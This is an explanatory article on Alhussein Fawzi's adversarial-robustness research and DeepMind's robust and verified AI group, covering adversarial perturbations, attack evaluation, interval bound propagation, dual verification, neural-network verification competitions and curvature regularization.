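# Alhussein Fawzi and DeepMind's Robust and Verified AI research

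## The 2019 research agenda and Fawzi's place in it

Alhussein Fawzi is a computer scientist known for geometric studies of why tiny changes to an image can make a neural network mislabel it, and later for using AI to discover algorithms. As a research scientist at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London, he also wrote papers with a group led by Pushmeet Kohli. The group approached this weakness the way a software engineer would, studying how to test networks, train them and prove that they behave as intended. Kohli, Dvijotham and colleagues (2019) set out the group's aims in a blog post on 28 March 2019, *Identifying and eliminating bugs in learned predictive models*.

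### Small changes and wrong answers

An image classifier takes in pixel values and returns a label. Most current classifiers are neural networks, which are stacks of simple arithmetic layers with millions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Training adjusts the parameters to reduce a loss, a number that is high when the network's outputs are wrong. In the post's example, a network correctly labels a photograph of a three-toed sloth with more than 99% confidence. Adding carefully calculated noise makes the same network label the picture a race car, again with more than 99% confidence. A person sees no difference, because the noise changes no pixel by more than 0.0078. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, that is about two of the 255 steps in an ordinary digital image.

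Noise of this kind is an adversarial perturbation, a small change to an input chosen to make a classifier change its answer. In the review article *The Robustness of Deep Networks*, Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2017) framed this as an optimisation problem in which, given a classifier f and an image x, one finds the smallest r for which f(x + r) ≠ f(x). The size of that r measures how robust f is at x, and equals the distance from x to the nearest point of the decision boundary, the surface where the classifier's label switches. For two well-known networks of the time, the average distance was about a hundredth of the typical size of a natural image, with both measured as the length of a vector of pixel values.

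Standard tests miss this because they measure average-case performance. Developers train a network on one set of examples and count its mistakes on another. Worst-case performance is how the network does on the least favourable input it might have to handle. To show how far the two can differ, Fawzi and colleagues use a toy task of telling vertical stripes from horizontal ones, in which every vertical image is also imperceptibly brighter. A simple classifier can get every image right from brightness alone, but a minute shift in brightness then reverses its answer. The review suggests, without proving it, that deep networks rely on similar proxies.

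Nobody can compute the worst case exactly for a large network, so researchers approximate it with an attack, usually projected gradient descent (PGD). PGD starts from the image and computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, which gives the direction of change that raises the loss fastest. It takes a small step in that direction, pulls the result back if the total change exceeds the allowed perturbation size, and repeats. In most of this work, the allowed size, written ε, caps the change to each pixel.

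The resulting score is adversarial accuracy, the share of test inputs still classified correctly after a given attack of limited size. It depends heavily on the attack. In *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018) attacked an ordinary network on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, with changes capped at 4 on a 255-point brightness scale. The network's accuracy was 38.0% after a one-step attack and 0.2% after twenty steps of PGD. Kohli and colleagues describe many models across the field that looked robust under weak attacks but fell to essentially 0% accuracy under stronger ones. An adversarial accuracy is therefore an upper estimate of worst-case accuracy, and a better attack can always lower it.

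At each step, adversarial training perturbs the current examples to raise the loss, typically with PGD, and then adjusts the parameters to lower the loss on those perturbed examples. It seeks parameters θ that minimise the average, over training pairs (x, y), of the largest loss ℓ(θ; x + r, y) that any permitted perturbation r can produce. Adversarial training was a leading defence and, unlike most others proposed, held up to a point when researchers tried stronger attacks. Uesato, Alayrac and colleagues (2019), in *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?*, cite an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model with 87% accuracy on unaltered images and 46% under attack with a cap of 8 on the 255-point scale. Ordinary networks could reach 96% on unaltered images.

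### From perturbations to specifications

The post's main point is that the sloth example is one case of a general problem. For a programmer, a bug is any behaviour inconsistent with a system's specification, meaning its intended functionality. For a neural network, Kohli and colleagues define a specification as a relation between inputs and outputs that must always hold. In the sloth case, the specification would be that every image within 0.0078 per pixel of this photograph keeps the label "sloth". The race-car picture is a counterexample, much like an input that crashes a program.

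Many specifications have nothing to do with image noise. The post mentions safety constraints that rule out catastrophic failures, and predictions that respect the laws of physics. *Verification of deep probabilistic models*, by Dvijotham, Garnelo and colleagues (2018), gives more concrete examples. A translation system should give equivalent translations after an innocuous change to the source sentence. A network that models a cumulative distribution function (the probability that some quantity falls below a given value) should give outputs that stay between 0 and 1 and never fall as the input rises.

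Kohli explained the reasoning behind this in an interview with Wiblin and Harris (2019), *Pushmeet Kohli on DeepMind's plan to make AI systems robust & reliable*. Programmers used to write down how a machine should do something. In machine learning, they show it examples of what it should do, but these are only a partial specification because they don't define what it should do on other inputs. A held-out test set is also incomplete in this way, whereas an explicit specification covers a whole region of inputs.

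Kohli and colleagues name three technical challenges. The first is searching efficiently for inputs on which a network breaks its specification, rather than waiting for a random sample to contain one. The second is training networks to satisfy specifications as well as fit data, because even plentiful data can produce a network that violates them. The third is proving mathematically that no input in a given set breaks the specification. Formal proof is needed because a search that finds no violation may have missed one. But proof methods developed for conventional software don't easily scale to networks with hundreds of millions of parameters and little structure to exploit. The group's own methods, including interval bound propagation and one based on duality in optimisation, were attempts to get usable guarantees with a manageable amount of computation.

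The outlook at the end of the post gives four directions for further work:

1. Use machine learning itself to build tests and verification methods, since people will find it harder to design good ones by hand as AI systems grow.
2. Develop public tools that show engineers how a system might fail before it does harm, which would take some standardisation.
3. Extend the study of adversarial examples beyond small image perturbations, to properties that matter directly in the real world.
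4. Learn specifications from partial human statements and from feedback on behaviour, because people often find "correct" behaviour hard to state precisely.

The last of these affects all the others. A proof covers only the specification that somebody wrote down, and a network can fully satisfy a badly chosen specification and still do harm. *Google's DeepMind asks what it means for AI to fail*, an article from the week of the post that survives on MacSurfer, opens with the need for more human involvement in setting the conditions under which networks operate. It also refers to an earlier DeepMind essay that distinguishes the ideal specification (what the designers want), the design specification (the objective they actually optimise) and the revealed specification (what the system does). The group's methods of testing, training and proof start once somebody has turned the ideal specification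 into a formula. Other DeepMind researchers were working on agents' incentives, side effects and reward modelling, where much of the difficulty is finding that formula.

### The group and its collaborators

The article quotes the post under a different title, "Towards Robust and Verified AI: Specification Testing, Robust Training, and Formal Verification". Wiblin and Harris still listed it under that title on 3 June 2019. DeepMind's website now uses the title about bugs, but the text covers the same agenda and has the same four names: Pushmeet Kohli, Krishnamurthy Dvijotham, Jonathan Uesato and Sven Gowal.

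In their closing notes, the four credit the work to the "Robust and Verified Deep Learning group" and list its members as themselves, Chongli Qin, Robert Stanforth and Po-Sen Huang. Other sources use different names for what is almost certainly the same team. Kohli spoke in the interview of the "safe and robust AI team", and MATS's biography *Krishnamurthy Dvijotham (Dj)* credits Dvijotham with co-founding "the robust and verified AI team". Kohli had joined DeepMind from Microsoft Research about two years before the interview and made robustness an initial focus, and by June 2019 was also in charge of DeepMind's science programme.

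Fawzi's name comes after the seven, in a list of fourteen contributors "across DeepMind" who had collaborated with the group. This list is the clearest evidence on membership, and it places Fawzi outside the group in March 2019.

Fawzi had come to the subject from signal processing. After a master's degree in electrical engineering at EPFL, the Swiss federal institute of technology in Lausanne, Fawzi took a doctorate there under Pascal Frossard and defended the thesis, *Robust image classification* (2016), on 16 December 2016. Fawzi then held a postdoctoral post in computer science at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA). The review article of November 2017 gives UCLA as Fawzi's only affiliation, while the listing for Fawzi's Cambridge seminar *Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (2018), held on 30 January 2018, gives both UCLA and DeepMind. Fawzi therefore moved to DeepMind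 no later than January 2018, and possibly a little before the new year, since journals print author notes with some delay.

The work from those years was about distances to decision boundaries and the shape of those boundaries. DeepFool, an algorithm by Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, estimates the smallest adversarial perturbation by treating the boundary near an image as flat. It finds the shortest step across that flat boundary, takes it, and repeats until the label changes. Fawzi and co-authors also constructed universal perturbations, single patterns that change the label a network assigns to most natural images, and traced them to the curvature of the decision boundaries.

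A further result compares adversarial perturbations with random noise. If an image has d pixel values and the decision boundary is not too curved, random noise has to be roughly √d times as large as the smallest adversarial perturbation to change the answer. For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels that factor is nearly 400, which helps explain how a network can tolerate random noise and still mistake a sloth for a race car after a much smaller adversarial perturbation. An adversary who can choose any perturbation within a random subspace of m dimensions needs one only about √(d/m) times as large as the smallest, so control over 1% of the dimensions reduces the factor to about ten.

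By 2017, Fawzi and colleagues had already argued in the review that nobody can test a network against every possible attack, a problem central to the post, and had called for formal certificates of robustness. Other researchers were calling for them too, so the overlap makes the collaboration unsurprising but doesn't show that Fawzi shaped the group's agenda.

At least four joint papers date from 2018 and 2019. Three are mentioned above, and the fourth is *Adversarial Robustness Through Local Linearization*. ML Anthology's index of Stanforth's publications, *Stanforth, Robert*, lists the paper's nine authors.

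| Paper | Year | Co-authors from the group | Strand of the agenda |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa* | 2018 | Uesato | Training |
| Dvijotham and colleagues, *Verification of deep probabilistic models* | 2018 | Dvijotham, Kohli | Formal proof |
| Uesato and colleagues, *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* | 2019 | Uesato, Huang, Stanforth, Kohli | Training |
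| *Adversarial Robustness Through Local Linearization*, in ML Anthology | 2019 | Qin, Gowal, Dvijotham, Stanforth, Kohli | Training |

Three of the four papers belong to the training strand, and none belongs to the testing strand. Between them, the two papers from 2019 have all seven members of the group as co-authors, so Fawzi's ties to the group extended beyond one colleague.

Fawzi also worked on robustness at DeepMind without Kohli's group. In *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018) asked whether a perfectly robust classifier is possible. They assumed that images come from a smooth generative model, a function that turns d random numbers into a picture, and proved a limit that holds for every classifier, however it is trained. Suppose that a change of one unit in the random numbers moves the picture by at most L, and that no class contains more than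 half of the images. Then more than 80% of images lie within 2L of an image that the classifier labels differently. The typical size of an image, after rescaling, is about √d, so when d is large and L is small by comparison, a small perturbation can change the label any classifier gives to most images. Hamza Fawzi worked at Cambridge and Omar Fawzi at Lyon, and none of the four people named in the acknowledgements was from Kohli's group.

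It is unclear whether Fawzi joined the group after March 2019. The papers list Fawzi's affiliation only as "DeepMind", without a team. An undated speaker biography from the University of Edinburgh describes Fawzi as a research scientist at Google DeepMind with an interest in robustness. An award profile, Innovators Under 35's *Alhussein Fawzi* (2023), covers only algorithm discovery. A later conference biography, RAISE Summit's *Alhussein Fawzi*, mentions "AI for Science" and Fawzi's subsequent role as co-founder and chief executive of Hiverge. None of the three names a robustness team. The joint papers establish a close collaboration, but not whether Fawzi ever formally belonged to the group.

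## How the group tested and verified networks

A specification can require that a quantity computed from a network's outputs stay below zero for every permitted input. For the sloth photograph, the quantity could be the highest score of any other label minus the score for "sloth". The group's tests and proofs both estimate the highest value this quantity can reach, called the largest violation. An attack tries particular inputs, so it gives a lower bound, and any value above zero is a failure. A verifier computes an upper bound, and a bound below zero proves that no failure exists. If the attack finds no failure and the verifier's bound is above zero, it remains unknown whether the network meets the specification.

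Failing to find an adversarial example doesn't prove that a network is robust. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) give an example in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, using an image of a handwritten eight. They ran 200 steps of projected gradient descent (PGD) from each of ten random starting points, and the network still classified the worst image PGD found as an eight. An exhaustive search then found a perturbation of the same permitted size that made the network classify the image as a two.

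### Weak attacks and gradient obfuscation

In *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (2018), Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues tested how far such mistakes had distorted published results. They retested five defences, first with attacks like those in the original evaluations and then with attacks designed for each defence. The attacks could change each pixel value by at most 8 on the 255-point scale for CIFAR-10, and by at most 2 for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs.

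| Defence | Test set | Accuracy, original type of attack | Accuracy, stronger attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| PixelDefend (moves the image towards the training data) | CIFAR-10 | 75% | 10% |
| JPEG compression | ImageNet | 15% | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | 36% | 1% |
| Guided denoiser (a network that cleans the image) | ImageNet | 75% | 0% |
| Adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 47% | 47% |

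Part of the explanation is gradient obfuscation, where the loss surface is so irregular that gradient-based attacks fail even though adversarial perturbations exist. The paper calls this gradient masking, and uses the term to include defences that remove the gradient or shrink it almost to zero. For example, JPEG compression has no usable gradient, and PixelDefend's gradient shrinks over a long series of cleaning steps.

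To get around this, Uesato and colleagues used an attack called SPSA, which needs no gradient. It nudges every pixel up or down at random, measures the loss, measures it again with every nudge reversed, and estimates the slope from the difference. It averages many such estimates, then takes a step as PGD does.

The guided denoiser failed for a simpler reason. Its original evaluation used perturbations made for the undefended classifier, and these may not work once a denoiser is added. The denoiser had also won a competition against more than 100 attacks, but their designers didn't know the defence. It was fully differentiable, and ordinary PGD on the denoiser and classifier together reduced accuracy to zero.

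Adversarial training held up. SPSA succeeded and PGD failed on only 0.2% of images, which suggests that PGD wasn't missing much, though the paper calls this evidence "far from conclusive". Other researchers reached similar conclusions about masked gradients at the same time. A year later, *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) still reported that most papers proposing defences were quickly shown by others to be incorrect. Fawzi is neither an author of the 2018 paper nor named in its acknowledgements, but later worked with the group on local linearity as a remedy.

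### Searching for rare failures in agents

The group also tested reinforcement learning agents, which learn by trial and error to earn rewards. Random testing requires many trials to estimate the risk of rare disasters. For example, to be reasonably confident that a car crashes less than once in 100 million miles, a manufacturer must drive it at least 100 million miles.

Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, trained a second network to predict how likely an agent is to fail from a given starting situation. A good agent fails too rarely to provide enough examples. One simulated humanoid, trained for fewer than 300,000 episodes, fell about once in 110,000. The predictor therefore learned from earlier versions of the same agent, which failed more often, and it received the stage of training as an input. To find a failure, the method draws many random starting situations,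 runs the agent on the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeats until the agent fails.

Across five driving agents in a racing simulator, the median number of episodes needed to find a crash fell from 1,000 to 5. For the humanoid, the median fell from 110,000 to 33. The median reduction per agent was 198-fold for driving and 3,100-fold for the humanoid. The humanoid search took 6 minutes of computing time instead of 77 hours, or 76 minutes including the predictor's training.

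The same predictor helps estimate how often an agent fails. The tester runs risky situations more often than they naturally occur, then gives their results less weight to correct for this. For the humanoid, estimating the failure rate to within a factor of three with 95% confidence took 15,000 episodes instead of 510,000.

The method depends on weaker agents failing in ways related to the finished agent's failures. The predictor may have no example of a failure that occurs only in the finished agent. The starting situations came from the agent's normal range, so the failures involved no doctored inputs. Kohli and colleagues describe a similar result for agents that navigated 3D mazes as well as humans on average. A search found surprisingly simple mazes in which the agents never reached the goal.

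In its acknowledgements, *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* thanks Fawzi, among others, for "helpful input". He co-wrote none of the papers on testing.

### Interval bound propagation

Interval bound propagation starts with a lower and an upper bound on every input. For a pixel at 0.5 with a cap of 0.1, these are 0.4 and 0.6. The method then carries the bounds through the network:

1. At a linear layer, which multiplies its inputs by a matrix W and adds a vector b, it rewrites each pair of bounds as a midpoint μ and a half-width r. The new midpoint is Wμ + b and the new half-width is |W|r, where |W| is W without its minus signs.
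2. At an activation function such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, it applies the function to both bounds. This works because the function never falls as its input rises.
3. After the last layer, it compares the lowest possible score of the correct label with the highest possible score of every other label. If the correct label still wins, no permitted perturbation can change the answer.

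The calculation takes about as much computation as running the network twice, but the bounds can be loose. For example, a network might have two inputs, x1 and x2, each between 0.4 and 0.6, and two units that both compute x1 + x2. Suppose the margin, which must stay above zero, is 0.1 plus the first unit minus the second. The units are always equal, so the true margin is always 0.1. The interval method gives each unit the range [0.8, 1.2] and treats the units as independent, so its lower bound on the margin is 0.1 + 0.8 − 1.2 = −0.3 and its upper bound is 0.1 + 1.2 − 0.8 = 0.5.

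The range [−0.3, 0.5] contains the true margin but also includes negative numbers, so the method can't prove that the margin is positive. Such a verifier is sound but incomplete, meaning its proofs are always right but it fails to prove some true properties. Gowal and colleagues reduce the looseness by merging the specification with the last linear layer. If the two units were the network's final outputs, their sums would cancel, giving a bound of exactly 0.1. But this merging can't extend through the earlier nonlinear layers.

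The bounds are also differentiable, so training can tighten them. Gowal and colleagues minimise κ ℓ(z, y) + (1 − κ) ℓ(ẑ, y), where y is the correct label, z is the network's ordinary output, ℓ is the usual loss, and ẑ is a pessimistic output with the correct label's score at its lower bound and every other label's score at its upper bound. Minimising this sum favours networks that classify well and are easy to verify. Training starts with κ = 1 and no perturbation, then gradually lowers κ to 1/2 and raises the perturbation size to its target.

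The table gives provable error rates, meaning the share of test images for which the verifier can't rule out a mistake. MNIST is a collection of handwritten digits. The caps are measured on a brightness scale from 0 to 1.

| Test set and cap | Previous best | Interval-trained, exact solver | Interval-trained, interval bounds alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 3.67% | 2.23% | 2.92% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 19.32% | 8.05% | 8.21% |
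| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 78.22% | 67.96% | 68.44% |

The last two columns are close because training had fitted the networks to the crude bounds. Earlier work had suggested that good results needed more elaborate verifiers. Even so, the best CIFAR-10 network had a guarantee on only about 32% of images, and an older method did better on CIFAR-10 at the smaller cap of 2/255. On ImageNet pictures shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels, the provable error rate was 93.87% at a cap of 1/255. Random guessing among the 1,000 classes would give 99.9%. Error on unaltered pictures also rose, from 48.84% with ordinary training to 84.04% with training for the guarantee.

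### The dual method

Dvijotham, Stanforth and colleagues had already developed a tighter bound in *A Dual Approach to Scalable Verification of Deep Networks* (2018). They treat verification as an optimisation problem, maximising the violation of the property being verified over all permitted inputs, subject to equations that define each layer's values from those of the previous layer. Solving this exactly is NP-hard, so no known method is efficient for every network.

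The dual method relaxes the equations that link the network's layers. It lets a layer's values differ from those computed from the previous layer, but adds each difference, times an adjustable multiplier, to the quantity it maximises. In an actual run of the network every difference is zero, so the relaxed maximum can't be lower than the true one. The relaxed problem splits into small problems, one for each neuron, and simple formulas solve most of them. The method then adjusts the multipliers to lower the maximum. Each setting gives a valid upper bound, so an engineer can stop at any time, and a bound below zero proves that the network has the property being checked.

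In the two-unit example, the violation is the negative of the margin, or −0.1 − u1 + u2, where u1 and u2 are the units' values. The relaxed problem maximises

−0.1 − u1 + u2 + λ1(u1 − x1 − x2) + λ2(u2 − x1 − x2).

With both multipliers at zero, the maximum is 0.3, the same as before, which doesn't prove the property. Setting λ1 = 1 and λ2 = −1 cancels the other terms and leaves a maximum of −0.1, which does prove it. In networks with many nonlinear layers, some gap usually remains even at the best multipliers, so this method is also sound but incomplete.

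Dvijotham and colleagues allowed 300 seconds for each problem and got nearly exact bounds on image classifiers with smooth activation functions, for perturbations of up to about 2 on the 255-point scale. They also tried other specifications. One network predicted from a software project's activity whether it would reach 40 commits within 250 days. They bounded how often an adversary could flip its prediction by altering the input features by up to 3% at each step.

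Fawzi isn't one of the paper's five authors. The paper cites the theorem by Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi as a contrasting line of work. The theorem concerns classifiers in general, whereas the dual method is used to search for a proof about one particular network.

### Verification of deep probabilistic models

Fawzi's one joint paper on formal proof, *Verification of deep probabilistic models*, extends the dual method to networks that use randomness. Such a network takes an input x and a latent variable z, a list of random numbers drawn from a normal distribution. Changing z changes the output, which is useful for generating pictures or representing uncertainty.

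Requiring a specification to hold for every random z is unworkable, because a normal distribution occasionally produces values so large that they can make almost any network output nonsense. Even networks that behave well nearly all the time would fail. Dvijotham and colleagues instead require that, for every x in a given set, the probability of a violation is at most ε (here a probability, not a perturbation size). The requirement still covers the worst-case x, since an adversary might choose the input, but it only has to hold with high probability over z, which is drawn at random.

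Sampling many values of z would estimate that probability but couldn't guarantee it. The paper first restricts z to a box, with lower limits α and upper limits β. Inside the box, the dual method gives an upper bound on the violation of the form g + ν·z, where g is a number and ν a vector, both depending on the multipliers. Since z is normal, the chance that this bound reaches zero has an exact formula. The paper then counts every z outside the box as a violation, which gives

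P(violation) ≤ Φ(g/‖ν‖) + P(z outside the box),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution and ‖ν‖ is the length of ν. Suppose that g is −3‖ν‖ and that z leaves the box 0.5% of the time. The first term is then about 0.13%, and the chance of a violation is at most 0.63%. A wider box shrinks the second term but loosens the bounds inside the network, so gradient descent adjusts the box and the multipliers together.

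The single experiment used a neural process, a network that sees a few points on a curve and predicts the rest. Dvijotham and colleagues trained it on cumulative distribution functions, which never fall. The part they verified had three hidden layers of 64 units. They gave the network points from a new curve and divided the horizontal axis into intervals 0.02 wide. For each interval, they computed an upper limit that the output stays below with at least 99% probability, and a similar lower limit. Both limits rose from left to right, as they should for such a curve.

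This is weaker than a proof that the predicted curves never fall, because a single curve could dip while staying between two rising limits. Proving that the curves never fall requires comparing the outputs at two inputs for the same z. The paper includes the correct formula for this, but the experiment didn't test it.

The paper is evidence that Fawzi took part in the group's formal work, but it doesn't show that Fawzi's research on geometry influenced that work. It cites none of Fawzi's geometric papers, relies mainly on the earlier dual method, and doesn't list each author's contributions.

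### What verifiers can prove now

These proofs covered small networks and narrow specifications, and verification has since extended to larger networks and broader specifications. The leading tools still propagate bounds, but they use sloping lines as well as flat intervals, and they add branch and bound, which splits a hard problem into easier cases. In the two-unit example, cutting each input range into five gives 25 boxes. The interval method then finds a margin between 0.02 and 0.18 in every box, which completes the proof. Cutting the 3,072 inputs of a CIFAR-10 image the same way would give 5 to the power of 3,072 boxes, so practical tools have to choose carefully what to split.

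Researchers compare verifiers in an annual competition, VNN-COMP. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* that the winner, α,β-CROWN, proved 1,493 properties and found counterexamples to another 1,082 in the main track. The largest network in the competition had 138 million parameters, compared with 17 million in the largest CIFAR-10 model that Gowal and colleagues trained.

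Parameter counts can mislead, however, because the difficulty of verification also depends on the architecture and on how many inputs may vary. Some tasks for the largest network let only one pixel change. One set of tasks covers vision transformers, which use the same basic design as modern language models. Its two networks had at most 76,000 parameters because their designers shrank them to make verification feasible. Another set, on image generation, includes vision transformers among networks of up to 68 million parameters, but only five inputs vary. No task in the competition comes close to a proof about a whole chatbot. The language task checks a classifier with about 4,000 parameters that receives each sentence as 30 numbers from a larger, unverified model.

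The range of specifications has widened more convincingly. The 2025 tasks included limits on power grids, the stability of a drone controller and advice to aircraft on avoiding collisions. For 2026 the organisers adopted a format that can describe several runs of one network (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). This format can express the comparison between two inputs that the 2018 experiment left untested. One new set of 50 tasks uses this kind of comparison to check for rising output in the collision-avoidance networks.

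Verifiers are also software and can have bugs. In 2025 the organisers counted 62 results that were wrong or lacked a required counterexample, all from three of the seven tools. Fifty-five came from a tool whose developer describes its proofs as unsound. Kaulen and colleagues also found counterexamples that worked on one machine but failed on another because of rounding. The 2026 rules therefore require every counterexample to be checked in a fixed software environment, though Ladner and colleagues accept that borderline cases will remain.

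α,β-CROWN won again in 2026. Second place went to vibecheck, which its developers built in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's AI programming tool. This partly fulfils the 2019 post's hope that AI would help to build verifiers. AI systems now write proofs about ordinary software too, but those proofs concern code with explicit structure, not behaviour spread across millions of learned parameters.

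## How Fawzi's geometry entered robust training

Fawzi's most general result at DeepMind was the limit theorem in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*. The work on curvature more directly affected how Kohli's group trained networks.

### A limit on every classifier

The theorem applies to images that come from a smooth function of d normally distributed random numbers, in which a one-unit change moves the image by at most L. Fawzi and colleagues proved that if no class contains more than half of the images, the share within any distance η of an image with a different label is at least

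1 − √(π/2) · e^(−(η/L)²/2).

With L = 1 and η = 2, the lower bound is 83%. If d is 10,000, a typical image has a size of about √d, or 100, so a perturbation 2% as large as the image can change the label of at least 83% of images.

The proof relies on a property of the normal distribution in many dimensions. No matter how a classifier divides the space of random numbers in half, most points lie close to the dividing surface. Points are farthest from the surface when it is flat, and even then about 95% of them are within 2 units of it. The 83% figure is lower because it comes from a simplified formula that covers any number of classes.

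To apply the theorem to CIFAR-10, Fawzi and colleagues trained an image generator with d = 100 and estimated its smoothness. The theorem then implied that for at least a quarter of images, a perturbation no larger than 0.10 times the typical image size would change the label. For an adversarially trained network, the measured figure was 0.0083 when the altered image had to be one the generator could produce. Without that restriction, it was 0.0020, compared with 0.0002 for an ordinary network. The bound therefore left a lot of room for improvement and didn't explain why existing networks were so fragile. Fawzi and colleagues also thought the bound was loose because their estimate of smoothness was cautious.

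A more basic objection is that real images may not come from a smooth function of many random numbers. The theorem applies to every classifier, including human vision, yet small perturbations don't seem to fool people. Fawzi and colleagues accept that if human vision really is robust, no such function can accurately model natural images. They suggest that a function of fewer random numbers, or a separate function for each class, might fit better.

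The group's training methods don't use this theorem. If Fawzi's geometry influenced them, it did so through curvature. That claim has four parts: adversarial training lowers curvature, low curvature makes a network robust, penalising curvature works in place of adversarial training, and the group built on that penalty.

### Adversarial training lowers curvature

Curvature is how fast the gradient of the loss changes as the input changes. For a CIFAR-10 image, the second derivatives of the loss form a 3,072 by 3,072 matrix called the Hessian. Each of its eigenvalues gives the curvature along one direction in the space of images. If all the eigenvalues are near zero, the loss is nearly linear around that image.

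Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues trained an ordinary network for 20 more passes through CIFAR-10, using images perturbed with DeepFool. Starting from a finished network helped them isolate the effect of the perturbed images. They then measured curvature at 100 random test images by comparing the gradient at each image with the gradient a short distance away. In the original network a few eigenvalues were large, and the extra training reduced them sharply. The same happened on SVHN, a dataset of house-number photographs.

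Lower curvature also made simple attacks almost as effective as complex ones. With changes capped at 4 on the 255-point scale, the retrained network's accuracy was 61.0% after a one-step attack and 56.9% after twenty steps of PGD. The same attacks reduced the original network's accuracy to 38.0% and 0.2%. When the loss is nearly linear, the first gradient points in roughly the right direction, so further steps add little.

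This effect depends on training with a strong enough attack. In *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019) trained CIFAR-10 networks with different numbers of PGD steps. With one or two steps, the loss became highly irregular, a case of gradient obfuscation, and a strong attack reduced accuracy to 0%. With four or more steps, the loss was close to linear and accuracy under the same attack was about 46%.

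### Low curvature and robustness

That curvature and vulnerability fall together doesn't show that one causes the other. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues therefore derived limits on the size of the smallest perturbation r that changes a label. They considered two classes and assumed that the loss near the image is approximately quadratic. Let c be the rise in loss needed to change the label, g the gradient, ν the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, and u the direction of that largest curvature. Then

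(‖g‖/ν)(√(1 + 2νc/‖g‖²) − 1) ≤ ‖r‖ ≤ (|g·u|/ν)(√(1 + 2νc/(g·u)²) − 1).

The lower limit holds because a perturbation of length α can raise the loss by at most ‖g‖α + να²/2, and this increase must reach c. The upper limit is the distance at which a step along u is certain to raise the loss by at least c.

Suppose that the gradient g has length 1, the loss must rise by 1, and g·u is 0.5. If the curvature is 4, the smallest successful perturbation has a length between 0.50 and 0.59. If the curvature is 12, the length is between 0.33 and 0.37. Tripling the curvature lowers both limits by at least a third. The two limits are equal when the gradient points along u. On CIFAR-10, the average alignment between the gradient and u, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.43 before the extra training and 0.90 after it.

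These limits support the claim only when the gradient stays the same, because a steeper gradient also makes a network easier to fool. They also rely on the quadratic approximation. Mustafa, Vandermeulen and Kloft (2020) removed that assumption in *Input Hessian Regularization of Neural Networks*. They proved a lower limit based on the greatest curvature anywhere in a region around the image, using the curvature of the gap between two classes' scores instead of the curvature of the loss. If the gap and its gradient are both 1, and the curvature is at most 4 or 12 throughout the region, their formula gives the same lower limits of 0.50 and 0.33.

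The theoretical case is fairly strong, but Mustafa and colleagues tested their curvature penalty only on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a similar dataset of small clothing images. On Fashion-MNIST it did better than a penalty on the gradient alone, but worse than adversarial training over most of the range of perturbation sizes they tried.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that robust networks have a more linear loss near the data. This was somewhat surprising in 2018, because one hypothesis was that being too linear makes networks vulnerable.

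### Penalising curvature directly

If adversarial training works by lowering curvature, then lowering it another way should also make a network robust. To test this, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues designed CURE (curvature regularization), which adds a regularizer, a term that training minimizes along with the ordinary loss.

Computing the whole Hessian for every image would be far too slow. But curvature tends to be high along the gradient, so CURE checks only one direction close to it. It takes the sign of each entry in the gradient, scales the result to length 1 to get a direction z, and moves the image a distance h along z. The penalty is the squared change in the gradient:

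‖∇ℓ(x + hz) − ∇ℓ(x)‖².

CURE needs two gradient computations for this penalty, whereas a strong attack in adversarial training needs about ten. It also starts from an ordinary trained network and needs only 20 more passes through the data.

Under 20 steps of PGD, with perturbations capped at 8 on the 255-point scale, CURE raised the adversarial accuracy of a wide CIFAR-10 network from 0.0% to 41.4%, compared with 45.8% for adversarial training. On a smaller network, CURE reached 36.3% and adversarial training 43.7%. CURE thus recovered most of the benefit of adversarial training. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues suggest the remaining gap might come from effects that second derivatives don't capture, or from poorly chosen settings. The experiment also doesn't fully isolate the effect of curvature, since CURE's penalty may change the size of the gradient too.

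Fawzi and his co-authors checked whether CURE was only hiding the network's weaknesses. Running PGD for 100 steps lowered accuracy only slightly, to 41.1%. SPSA, a gradient-free attack that Uesato and others had used to expose weak defences, left it at 44.5%. Uesato also co-wrote the CURE paper, so Fawzi's geometric work used the group's approach to testing before the group used the geometry in its larger training project.

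### The local linearity regularizer

That project was the 2019 paper by Qin, Fawzi and colleagues. They describe their work as "closely related" to the CURE paper and repeat its finding that adversarial training reduces curvature. This is the clearest evidence that the group built on Fawzi's geometric work.

Their motivation also came from the group's work on weak attacks. Adversarial training on large images took a lot of computation because each update required many PGD steps, and using fewer steps led to gradient obfuscation. If training kept the loss nearly linear around each image, a few steps might be enough.

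Qin and colleagues measure the largest error in the straight-line prediction of the loss, over every perturbation δ of permitted size ε:

γ(ε, x) = max |ℓ(x + δ) − ℓ(x) − δ·∇ℓ(x)|.

If the loss were exactly quadratic, the error for each δ would be half the size of δ·Hδ, where H is the Hessian. The measure therefore reflects curvature, but over the whole permitted neighbourhood. CURE compares the gradient at only two points. The measure also leads to a simple bound:

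|ℓ(x + δ) − ℓ(x)| ≤ |δ·∇ℓ(x)| + γ(ε, x).

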